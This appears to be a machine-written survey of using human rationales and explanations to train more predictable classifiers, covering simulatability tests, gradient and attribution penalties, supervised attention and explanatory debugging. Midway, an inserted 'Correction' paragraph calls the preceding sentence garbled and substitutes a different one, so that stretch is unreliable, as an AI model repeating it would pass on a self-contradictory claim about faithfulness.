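# Using human understanding of how a model predicts to train more predictable models

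## What it means to predict a model, and how it is measured

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a question, and returns an output, such as a label, a number or a passage of text. The model's prediction process is the features, concepts or steps its output depends on. Two models can give the same answers through different prediction processes. For example, if a company wants to separate complaints from its other email, one model might rely on angry wording and mentions of faulty goods, and another on a footer that the company's web form adds to every message, because most complaints in the training data came through the form. The two models agree on almost all of that data, but they stop agreeing once the company redesigns its form and the footer changes.

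People usually contribute only the correct label for each example when such a model is trained, but they could contribute more. A clerk who labels an email a complaint can also mark the sentence that makes it one, and someone who has watched the model work can often tell that it reacts to the footer. A human reason is any statement by a person of why an input should get its label. Developers hope that training on such knowledge will produce a model whose outputs people can predict, but it may instead produce one that is correct more often. A developer can tell which has happened only by measuring predictability and accuracy separately.

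### Knowing the task and knowing the model

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, supply a notation for this. Write $f(x)$ for the correct label of an input $x$ and $g(x)$ for the model's output. The model errs wherever the two differ. A person has an approximation of each: $f^H$, what she takes the right answer to be, and $g^H$, what she thinks the model will output. Two quantities follow:

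$$\text{accuracy} = P[g(x) = f(x)], \qquad \text{predictability} = P[g^H(x) = g(x)].$$

Predictability is how accurately an observer can say in advance what a model will output. The correct label does not appear in its definition.

A clerk with twenty years in the complaints department has an excellent $f^H$ but may not know what the software will do with the next email. An engineer who has found the footer can predict the software's output even for mail in a language he cannot read. Chen, Feng and colleagues make the same point with the example of an alien who knows no human language. If the alien is shown that the word "basketball" matters to a topic classifier, it learns that the classifier files such texts under sports, but not what sports are or where the classifier goes wrong.

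Both kinds of knowledge can become training signals. A person's knowledge of the task can restrict how a model makes its predictions. Chen, Feng and colleagues distinguish judgements of relevance (race should not count when a court's software predicts reoffending) from judgements of mechanism (more education should lower the predicted risk, not raise it). During training, a developer can penalise any use of race and any weight with the wrong sign. Such judgements can be mistaken. In one collection of hotel reviews, the word "Chicago" was a useful sign of a fake, partly because the hired writers of the fakes were all writing about Chicago hotels. Few people would guess this. If a developer followed human judgement and stopped the model from using the word, the model would lose some accuracy on those reviews but would probably be easier to predict.

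People's knowledge of a model can be used in training in several ways. The engineer can report the footer and have the model corrected. A developer can also collect people's guesses about several candidate models and keep the one they predict best, which is the idea behind the work of Lage and colleagues. Another option is to train the model's explanations. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, suggested rewarding a language model when others can infer its answers from its explanations, and Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, suggest something similar.

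### Why accuracy passes for predictability

An observer who knows the task perfectly but knows nothing about the model predicts the correct label every time, so $g^H = f$, and her score at predicting the model equals the model's accuracy. If retraining raises that accuracy from 80% to 95%, her score rises to 95% too, even though she understands the model no better. Her predictions fail only when the model makes an error, which is when predicting its output would have been useful.

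To keep people from scoring well just by guessing the correct label, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, drew half their test inputs from cases the model got right and half from cases it got wrong. Someone who always guesses the correct label then scores only 50%.

The table applies this to four invented email sorters. The observer knows what a complaint is and has read whatever explanation the software displays.

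| Invented model | Accuracy | Predictability on ordinary mail | Predictability when half the test cases are errors | Faithful explanation? | Accuracy on another company's mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags every email with the word "refund", and displays that rule | 60% | 100% | 100% | Yes | 60% |
| Large network with fluent written explanations and no visible pattern to its errors | 95% | 95% | 50% | No | 93% |
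| The same network, with a printout of all its weights as the explanation | 95% | 95% | 50% | Yes | 93% |
| Flags every email with the web-form footer, and displays that rule | 92% | 100% | 100% | Yes | 55% |

A clerk can always foresee what the "refund" rule will do, and so can plan around its frequent errors. The network is usually right, but nobody expects the errors it makes. The two look almost equally predictable on ordinary mail, and they differ clearly only in the column where half the cases are errors.

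The last column shows robustness, which is how well accuracy holds up on out-of-distribution data (test data from a different source than the training data). The footer is a spurious feature, one that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. The model that relies on it fails completely at the second company. Because the model is predictable, someone can foresee this failure and ask for a correction, but predictability does not make the model robust.

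Faithfulness is a property of an explanation, not of the model's behaviour. It is the degree to which the explanation matches what drove the output. An explanation can be faithful in this sense and still be useless for predicting the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues give the example of a printout of the model's weights, which is perfectly faithful because a computer can run the weights and reproduce every output, but from which no person can predict anything. Mayne and colleagues use a more practical definition, under which a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model on related inputs. The printout doesn't meet that standard.

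Correction: the last sentence above is garbled and should read: "An explanation can be true and still be useless to the person reading it."

For classifiers, the usual explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Software often displays it as coloured words. A highlight, which is a clerk's reason given by marking words, can look identical on the screen, but it describes $f$, while the attribution describes $g$. A training procedure can use the difference between them.

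How highly people rate an explanation is a poor guide to how well it helps them predict the model. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had annotators rate the factual and logical quality of explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models. The ratings had a correlation of about 0.01 with how well the explanations let people infer the models' other answers. Annotators agreed with one another far more (0.39), so noise in the ratings does not explain the result.

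### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Simulatability is a model's predictability as measured by a test in which a simulator, either a person or another model, guesses the model's outputs, often with the help of an explanation. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed two versions of the test in 2017, and Hase and Bansal turned both into controlled experiments.

Forward simulation means guessing the output on a new input. In the original proposal the simulator saw the input together with its explanation, which often gives the game away: some explanations include the model's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore separated the inputs they explained from the inputs they tested:

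1. The simulator studies 16 examples with their correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. Without access to those examples, the simulator guesses the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The simulator goes back to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. The simulator guesses again on the new inputs from step 2.

The change in accuracy from step 2 to step 4 is the estimated effect of the explanations. No group reread the examples without explanations, so some of any improvement could come from the second reading, in which case the estimate would be too high. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) follows a similar order with language models as simulators, and also withholds explanations in the final phase.

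In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an input, its correct label and the model's output, then guesses the model's output on an edited version of the input. In a second round, the simulator also sees an explanation of the original output. Hase and Bansal chose the edits so that half of them left the output unchanged. The test can reveal misleading explanations, as in an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues. A model answers "yes" to whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will then expect it to answer "yes" for penguins. If it answers "no", it is correct about penguins, but its explanation misled the reader.

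The difficulty of the test depends largely on how the questions are edited. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) altered the same questions in seven ways. Before people saw any explanation, their accuracy at predicting the model's answers ranged from 36% to 82%, depending on the type of edit. If an edit changes a question too much, the model's original answer no longer helps people predict the new one. For example, people can't infer what a model believes a dollar bill weighs from its comparison of the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. Mayne and colleagues avoid this problem by taking similar cases from real datasets, such as two patients whose records differ in at most two features.

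### How much credit the explanation deserves

A simulator who starts at 90% can improve by 10 points at most, while one who starts at 60% has room for 40. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the room available and call the result the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

In an invented example, a simulator correctly predicts 73% of a model's outputs unaided and 90% with explanations. The gain is $(0.90 - 0.73)/(1 - 0.73) = 0.17/0.27$, or about 0.63, which means the explanations removed a net 63% of the wrong predictions. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction with explanations, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions less accurate. Mayne and colleagues found gains between 0.11 and 0.37 for 18 recent language models, using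 other language models as simulators.

Suppose the invented model is retrained to behave more as people expect, so that simulators predict 90% of its outputs unaided and 94% with explanations. The gain drops to $0.04/0.10 = 0.40$, although the model has become easier to predict both with and without explanations. This is because the gain measures how much the explanations help, which can shrink as a model becomes easier to predict without them. In real data, too, simulators given explanations predicted Gemini 3 Flash slightly better than the small open model Gemma 3 4B (82.4% against 81.2%), but Gemma has the higher gain (0.37 against 0.31) because it was harder to predict without them. A developer who rewarded only the gain would favour a model that people find hard to predict until they read its explanations over one that was easy to predict all along. A developer who wants predictable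 behaviour therefore needs to look at accuracy both with and without explanations.

A positive gain also does not prove that an explanation describes the model's own process. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The GPT-5 models' own explanations gave a gain of 0.36 and the replacements gave 0.32, the widest difference among the five model families. Any competent account of why someone might give that answer would therefore have provided most of the benefit.

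### What people learn from explanations of finished models

Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates on two small neural networks. One judged whether film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input and shows the weights of the main features.
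- Anchor gives a rule, such as the presence of a word, under which the output almost always stays the same.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that flips the output.
- Prototype shows the stored case that the input most resembles.
- Composite combines the other four.

Before seeing explanations, the students correctly guessed 62.7% of outputs on text and 70.7% on tabular records. The table gives the percentage-point change afterwards, with the same responses grouped first by data type and then by test.

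| Explanation | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two bold figures are statistically significant, and with twenty comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be expected to look significant by chance. The 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points either side of each estimate, so the other methods could still have moderate benefits. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would guess correctly, so an explanation that looks helpful cannot be assumed to help.

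In one example, the network rated the film review "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Anchor's rule for that output was the single word "bittersweet". The edited review began "A teary film", so the rule no longer applied and couldn't help the students predict the new output. The output had flipped to negative. Of the 13 responses, 7 were correct, and no method improved on the first round.

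A year later, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) gave people much more information about the model. Its 173 participants worked with models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are only about 60% accurate at this task themselves, so participants could not rely on knowing the right answer instead of understanding the model. During their training, participants could edit a review and watch the model's output, confidence and attributions change as they typed.

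Explanations did not make people better at guessing the model's output. For a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% for people who had seen the weights. For BERT, a neural language model, it was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients, both of which are attribution methods. None of these differences is significant. The linear result is more informative because the weights are the model, so they are certain to be a faithful explanation of it. People still could not add up dozens of small weights in their heads. Arora and colleagues also cite an experiment on property prices in which people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

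The participants had still learned something about the model. The researchers also asked them to edit reviews to lower the model's confidence. People who had seen a list of the most influential words, taken from a linear model that imitates BERT, flipped BERT's output on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations. Knowing a few words that push a model one way is enough to steer it, but predicting its output on a whole review requires knowing how all the words combine.

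Those models are small and old. Language models can now explain themselves in prose, but there is still only modest evidence that this helps people predict them. Hong and Roth asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct guess because of a convincing detail in the explanation that was irrelevant to the new question. The sample is small and GPT-4 is several generations behind, but a large rise in confidence with only a small rise in accuracy is bad for anyone who has to rely on the model.

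The Prototype result in the table suggests another approach. When people cannot learn to predict a finished model from its explanations, a developer can use training to change the model or the explanations it gives. LIME and Anchor describe a network that has already been trained, whereas Prototype is itself a network, built to classify cases by their resemblance to stored ones. It lost less than two points of accuracy on either dataset. One significant result with a wide interval is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the property-price experiment, where people's success depended on how simple the model was.

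## Training a model to use the evidence people point to

If a clerk marks "arrived broken" as the reason an email is a complaint, and the model's attributions fall on the web-form footer, a training procedure can treat the mismatch as a kind of error and reduce it along with the wrong labels. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, describe the usual form of such a procedure. An input has $L$ elements, such as words. The person's marks are numbers $a_1,\dots,a_L$, usually 1 for a marked word and 0 for the rest, and the model's attributions are $\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_L$. Training minimises

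$$\text{label loss} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{L} \text{dist}(a_i, \hat a_i),$$

where the label loss is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, dist measures how far apart two numbers are, and $\lambda$ sets how much the mismatch counts. The developer needs marks only during training, and the finished model works on unmarked inputs. Methods of this kind differ mainly in how they compute the attributions. With a poor choice, training can change the attributions and leave the prediction process as it was.

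### Marking what should not count

In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used one of the simplest attributions for a neural network, the input gradient. This is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly. In their method a person marks the features that should not matter, which is the reverse of a highlight. A feature that matters can still have a small gradient when the model is already confident, and nobody knows in advance how large it ought to be. At an irrelevant feature, it ought to be zero. The full objective is

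$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \lambda_1\underbrace{\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log \hat y_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \lambda_2\underbrace{\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}}.$$

Here $n$ runs over the $N$ training examples, $d$ over the $D$ features of an input and $k$ over the $K$ possible labels. The value $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label of example $n$ and 0 otherwise, $\hat y_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives to that label, and $x_{nd}$ is the value of feature $d$. The entry $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ of example $n$ as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, so unmarked examples add nothing to the "right reasons" term. The $\theta_i$ are the model's weights, and weight decay is a common way to keep them small.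 The numbers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the two penalties.

Developers normally choose such strengths by trying several and keeping the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. That fails here because held-out data from the same source contain the same spurious feature, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues instead raise $\lambda_1$ until the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms are about equal in size. They used 1,000 in most of their experiments. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small did little harm. If $\lambda_1$ is far too large, the label loss has almost no effect and the model does no better than guessing.

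### Two features that always agree

A small invented example shows what the penalty does. Every training input has two features, which are either both 1 or both −1. The label is positive when they are 1 and negative when they are −1. The model computes $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and gives the positive label a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Any two weights that add up to 4 produce $z = \pm 4$ in training, so the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.98. At test time the second feature flips sign, so (1, 1) becomes (1, −1).

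| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Probability of the correct label in training | "Right reasons" penalty if a person marks feature 2 | Sum of squared weights | Probability at test of the label that feature 1 indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0.98 | 3.72 | 8 | 0.50 |
| (4, 0) | 0.98 | 0 | 16 | 0.98 |
| (0, 4) | 0.98 | 14.87 | 16 | 0.02 |

The labels don't determine which of these rows the model learns. Weight decay favors (2, 2) because spreading the weight over both features keeps the sum of squares low. Neural networks behave similarly. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), a master's thesis on the same method, describes a network that learned a diagonal boundary using both features, although either one could have separated the two classes.

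A single mark on the second input changes the preferred weights from (2, 2) to (4, 0). With two labels, the gradient in the penalty is $(1-2p)\,w_2$, where $p$ is the probability of the positive label. The penalty on one training example is $(0.964 \times 2)^2 = 3.72$ for weights (2, 2) and zero for (4, 0). With $\lambda_2 = 0.0001$, the value Ross and colleagues used, weight decay favours (2, 2) by only 0.0008, so even a tiny $\lambda_1$ outweighs it.

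Suppose someone expects the model to rely on feature 1, so on the flipped inputs she predicts that it will output whichever label feature 1 indicates. The model with weights (4, 0) gives that label a probability of 0.98, and she is right every time. The model with weights (2, 2) gives each label a probability of 0.5, so she cannot predict its output, and the model with weights (0, 4) always outputs the other label. If the correct labels at test time followed feature 2, the model with weights (4, 0) would be wrong on every flipped input, but she would still predict its outputs correctly. The penalty brings the model closer to the expectations of whoever made the marks, which improves accuracy only if those expectations are right about the task.

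### Experiments with planted evidence

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data to which they had added a misleading feature. One dataset consisted of handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A small network scored 96% when trained and tested on digits without squares, but only 55% when trained and tested on digits with them. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, accuracy returned to the level of a network trained without squares.

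In another experiment, the researchers attached measurements of iris flowers to tumour records so that either part could identify the class. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test records. When they trained the network with the flower measurements marked as irrelevant, its accuracy was almost the same whether or not the test records included them.

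The tiny coloured images in a third dataset obeyed two rules. The four corner pixels had the same colour, and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. Networks consistently learned the rule about corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant made them learn the other rule, but this required marking about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data. When every training batch included some marked images, 50 were enough. With intermediate penalties, networks used a mixture of both rules, which is harder to anticipate than either rule alone.

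The method also has a version for when nobody knows which features to mark. The developer trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients as irrelevant, trains another model, and repeats. An expert then picks the model whose reasons look best. One repetition was enough to overcome the grey squares, but on newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable across repetitions.

In the digit and flower experiments, the researchers knew exactly where the misleading feature was because they had put it there. A developer with that knowledge could delete it. A misleading feature that overlaps with the real evidence is a harder test.

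### Gradients that miss what the model uses

A gradient describes only what happens when a feature changes slightly. In the two-feature example, we could replace the weighted sum with $z = 4\tanh(10x_2)$, an S-shaped function of feature 2 that is steep at 0 and almost perfectly flat at 1 and −1. This model fits the training data as well as the others and relies only on feature 2. Yet its gradient at every training input is about 0.0000003, so the penalty is practically zero. At test time it is as wrong as the model with weights (0, 4). The thesis reports a milder version of this on a simple two-dimensional problem. When the penalty was much larger than the label loss, the model learned to set its gradients to zero in regions near the edge of the data.

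Some versions penalise the gradient of the loss instead of the gradient of the summed log probabilities. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) shows that in a linear model this penalty equals the model's error multiplied by its squared reliance on the unwanted concept. The penalty is therefore zero whenever the model fits the data exactly, even if the model relies only on that concept. In the two-feature example, switching to the gradient of the loss would reduce the penalty on weights (2, 2) from 3.72 to 0.0013.

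*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (Erion, Janizek and colleagues, 2019) replaces the gradient with a measure called expected gradients. This measure averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference, which is another training input, to the input under study. It multiplies that average by the difference in the feature's value between the two inputs, then averages the results over many references. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the references. For the tanh model, a reference from the opposite class contributes a change in $z$ from −4 to 4. With balanced classes, feature 2 receives an attribution of 4 on a positive example, which a penalty could reduce.

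The marks are different as well. An attribution prior, in the sense of Erion and colleagues, is any penalty on a pattern of attributions, so a person can express general knowledge without marking individual examples. They tried three:

- Neighbouring pixels should have similar attributions. On small photographs this more than doubled accuracy under heavy noise, but accuracy on clean images fell from 93% to 85%.
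- Genes that interact should have similar attributions. This improved predictions of how leukaemia patients' cells respond to drugs. The same penalty on plain gradients gave no significant improvement.
- A few features should carry most of the attribution. With only 100 patients to train on, this predicted ten-year survival better than other ways of encouraging sparse models, over 200 repetitions.

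When the researchers in the gene experiment replaced the network of gene interactions with a random one, the benefit disappeared, so the improvement came from the biological knowledge itself. This control matters because Robik Shrestha and colleagues found that even irrelevant highlights could raise accuracy on questions about pictures.

### Penalising groups of features

In *Interpretations are Useful*, Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2020) used contextual decomposition, which scores a whole group of features at once. The algorithm tracks an input through the network's layers and splits the result into $\beta$, the contribution of the chosen group, and $\gamma$, everything else. A person supplies a target for $\beta$, and the penalty is the distance between $\beta$ and that target. For example, the target for a sticker in a photograph is zero.

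Their main experiment used skin photographs. About half of the benign images contained a coloured patch and none of the cancerous ones did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. The researchers wrote a program to find the patches by colour, then penalised the patches' contribution to the network's predictions. The table gives the results on test images without patches and on two sets of altered digits. The skin figures are AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random cancerous image above a random benign one, and the digit figures are accuracy.

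| Test | No penalty | Gradient penalty | Expected gradients | Contextual decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin images without patches | 0.87 | 0.75 | not run | 0.89 |
| Digits with a grey square in a corner | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Digits whose colours change at test time | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

All three penalties deal with the grey squares. The skin result is less impressive than it looks, because leaving the patched images out of training gave 0.88. The comparison with the gradient penalty is also uneven, because memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to train with that penalty in small batches and with little tuning. They could not run expected gradients on the skin images at all, which they attributed to its speed and memory use. Erion and colleagues reply that errors in the reimplementation made their method look slow.

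In the coloured-digit test, each digit had its own colour in training, and the colours were inverted in the test. This is the difficult case because colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so nobody can mark one without marking the other. Rieger and colleagues instead penalised the contribution of single pixels, because a single pixel carries colour but no shape. That raised accuracy from almost zero to 31%, still far below what networks achieve on ordinary digits.

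They also tested a judgement many people would readily make, that race should not count when software predicts reoffending. A small network wrongly flagged 47% of black defendants who did not reoffend and 22% of white ones. Hiding race from the network barely changed this (44% and 23%). When the researchers trained it to place more importance on race, the rates fell to 39% and 20%, with no loss of accuracy. Their explanation is that features such as age are distributed differently in the two groups, so the network needs information about race to use those features properly. These results come from only five runs, but a developer who followed the common judgement would have missed the improvement.

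### Supervised attention

Supervised attention trains a model with highlights of the evidence that should count, whereas the methods so far mostly penalise evidence that should not. Attention is a set of weights that a network computes for the parts of its input, such as words or sentences, before combining them. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that classified film reviews by weighting their sentences. One learned the weights from the review labels alone. The other also learned from people's highlights, weighting each sentence by the probability that a person would highlight it. The network without highlights classified 88.5% of the test reviews correctly and the one with highlights 90.0%, a difference of only three reviews in a test set of 200.

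Attention is easy to supervise because the network already computes it, but the network can also easily learn to match the target attention without changing anything else. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a language model to judge film reviews and penalised the gap between human highlights and the attention in its top layer, which Stacey and colleagues, among others, had also supervised. They then used attribution methods that had played no part in training to measure how much the model relied on each word. The plausibility scores in the table show how well each method ranks the words people marked above the rest, with 100 for a perfect ranking. Rollout follows attention through all the layers, and ALTI and DecompX also trace how information passes through the whole model.

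| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on the same source | F1 on other film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 93.1 |
| Strict limit on rollout mismatch | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 |

F1 is a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms. The penalty on top-layer attention more than doubled the score of the attribution method it targeted, but the scores of the other methods changed little or not at all. The lower layers could still use unmarked words, because top-layer attention does not show what those layers do. A user who saw this model's attention would think it read reviews as people do and would be wrong about what drives its output.

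When Ferreira and colleagues forced the rollout attributions to match the highlights closely, every other attribution method also showed the model relying more on the marked words, but its accuracy fell on both sources. The better results on other film reviews came from the model whose reliance on those words had hardly changed, so greater reliance is unlikely to explain them.

### Training on the marked region itself

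A developer can avoid using attributions. In *Machine Learning from Explanations*, Tao and Shokri (2025) alternate between two training steps. In the first, the network trains on whole images and their labels as usual. In the second, the method blanks out everything outside the region people marked, runs the masked image through the early layers, and adjusts only an added layer so that the whole image produces similar internal features. Tao and Shokri argue that when a single objective combines both aims, the two gradients can push the same weights in opposite directions and cancel out. In their bird experiment, a combined objective reduced accuracy from 86.0% to 77.2%.

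They compared the method with label-only training and with the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues on small sets of images. Two tasks used drawings, and the third used photographs of two bird species that differ only in beak size. Agreement is the average share of test images on which two models, trained separately on the same data, give the same answer.

| Task and number of training images | Accuracy: labels only | Accuracy: gradient penalty | Accuracy: two steps | Agreement: labels only | Agreement: gradient penalty | Agreement: two steps |
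|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox or cat, 50 | 59.4% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 56.0% | 60.0% | 92.7% |
| Triangle up or down, 50 | 72.6% | 64.9% | 83.9% | 71.1% | 66.9% | 94.9% |
| Two bird species, 60 | 68.4% | 74.9% | 86.0% | 58.4% | 75.3% | 87.0% |

Unlike accuracy, agreement between retrained models indicates how much of an observer's knowledge of one model would apply to another. Two models that are each 75% accurate, with unrelated errors, would agree on 62.5% of images ($0.75^2 + 0.25^2$). The fox-and-cat models agreed on 92.7%, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. An observer who has learned how one of them behaves could apply most of that knowledge to a retrained copy. With label-only training, the observer would have to learn a nearly new model after each retraining.

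Tao and Shokri also tested reliance through behaviour, since an attribution penalty can change a model's attributions without changing what it relies on. They cut a vertical slice from each triangle, leaving a pentagon that points the same way. Models trained on 100 triangles with the two-step method judged 85.5% of the pentagons correctly, against 67.3% for label-only training. Planted clues still lowered accuracy. When the fox and cat drawings had a telltale square in one corner, two-step models trained on 1,000 of them reached 72.8% on clean images, compared with 90.3% after training on clean images. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot force a model to use only the right reasons. The networks were very small by current standards, with two or three convolutional layers.

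### What a mark cannot express

A highlight marks which parts of the input are important. Hartmann and Sonntag point out that it cannot convey anything else, such as background knowledge or a causal mechanism. In the triangle task, the rule is that the point lies above the base, but the highlight is only a patch that covers the point and some of the base. A model could use that patch and still learn a different rule, such as one about how many dark pixels it contains. The model has to learn the right rule from the labels, and a few examples may not be enough.

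Marks also leave out direction. The gradient penalty squares the gradient, so it treats a feature that raises the predicted risk the same as one that lowers it. In Chen, Feng and colleagues' terms, marks convey relevance but not mechanism. Ross and colleagues add that single pixels mean little to people, which makes it hard to decide what to mark. Penalties on groups of pixels or on relations between genes can convey more, but for each one a researcher has to translate the knowledge into a formula.

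### Whether people predicted the trained models better

None of these studies tested whether training on marks helped people predict the model's outputs. Most report accuracy, but when accuracy rises, an observer who always guesses that the model will give the correct label is right more often without understanding the model any better.

Strout and colleagues showed human judges a review, the label both networks gave it and the three sentences each network weighted most heavily, then asked which network's sentences better supported the label. The judges preferred the network trained on highlights for 43% of reviews and the other network for 20%, and rated the two equal for 36%. This did not test whether the sentences help people predict the label, because the judges already knew it. The comparison also left out errors, since both networks had classified all 166 reviews correctly. On the reviews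 that both networks got wrong, of which there were at most 34, Strout and colleagues noticed that the network trained on highlights tended to pick sentences that supported its wrong answer, while the other tended to pick sentences that supported the correct one. Sentences that match the output, right or wrong, might help a reader anticipate it, but nobody tested this.

The closest thing to a prediction test is a pilot with 11 people in the 2018 thesis. It used images of digits that an attack had altered to make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Participants did not see the original label and were asked what a reasonable classifier would answer. For handwritten digits, their answers matched the model's for 16.4% of the images that fooled a network trained with a gradient penalty and 2.0% of those that fooled an ordinary network. For photographs of house numbers, the figures were 46.3% and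 40.0%. This suggests that a gradient penalty can make a model's errors look more sensible to people. However, the attack produced different images for each network, and the penalty applied equally to every pixel instead of using marks made by people.

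## Inspecting how a model predicts and correcting it during training

A clerk who marks "arrived broken" in a complaint says what should count, but she does so without seeing how the software reads the email. She may spend an afternoon marking words the model already uses and never find out about the web-form footer. If the software showed her what its output depended on, she could correct the actual fault. Hartmann and Sonntag call this explanation-based debugging: a person finds a fault by reading the model's explanation of an output, and fixes it by correcting the explanation. The work runs in a loop:

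1. A program chooses an example, often one the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the person the model's output and an explanation of it.
3. The person corrects the output, the explanation or both.
4. The program converts the correction into a form that training can use, and retrains the model.
5. The person sees the new outputs and explanations, and the loop starts again.

This could make a model more predictable even if the person's corrections have little effect, because she sees more of how the model predicts in every round.

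### Explanatory debugging

Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, tested the loop with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Their prototype, EluciDebug, looked like an email program and sorted messages from two online discussion groups into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It began with only five labelled messages in each folder, plus 1,185 unlabelled ones.

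The classifier was multinomial naive Bayes, a simple method that counts words. It gives folder $c$ a probability for message $d$ as follows:

$$P(c\mid d)\;\propto\; P(c)\prod_n P(w_n\mid c)^{f_n}, \qquad P(w_n\mid c)=\frac{p_{nc}+F_{nc}}{\sum_x p_{xc}+\sum_x F_{xc}}.$$

$P(c)$ is the share of labelled messages that are in the folder. $f_n$ is the number of times word $n$ occurs in the message, and $F_{nc}$ is the number of times it occurs in the folder's labelled messages. $p_{nc}$ is usually 1, and it keeps a word that has never appeared in a folder from making the product zero.

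Kulesza and colleagues chose this method because a program can display all of it. They started the classifier with ten words because tests with up to 50 brought no improvement. For each message, users saw a bar chart of the folder sizes and a cloud of the message's words, with larger type for words that favoured one folder more strongly. Another panel listed every word the classifier used. Users could add words, delete them or drag a bar to make a word count for more. Arrows showed what each action had changed, and an undo button reversed the action.

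Dragging a bar changes $p_{nc}$, as if the user had added imaginary occurrences of the word. Suppose the ten words together occur 40 times in each folder's labelled messages, and "goalie" occurs once in hockey and never in baseball. With every $p$ at 1, "goalie" has a probability of 2/50 in hockey and 1/50 in baseball, so it favours hockey by 2 to 1. If the user raises the hockey bar until $p$ is 9, the hockey probability becomes 10/58 and the word favours hockey by 8.6 to 1. As users labelled more messages, the real counts would gradually outweigh the imaginary ones, so EluciDebug rescales $p$ to preserve the correction's relative strength.

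A comparison group of 37 people used a version with no explanations, in which they could only label messages. The other 40 had the full version. Everyone had 30 minutes to make the classifier as accurate as possible.

| Average per person | Labels only | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 182 | 47 |
| Words added, removed or reweighted | 0 | 61 |
| Gain in F1 per action | 0.16% | 0.34% |
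| Final F1 with the short word list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Final F1 if the classifier uses every word in the labelled messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Score on a test of understanding (maximum 24) | 10.4 | 15.8 |

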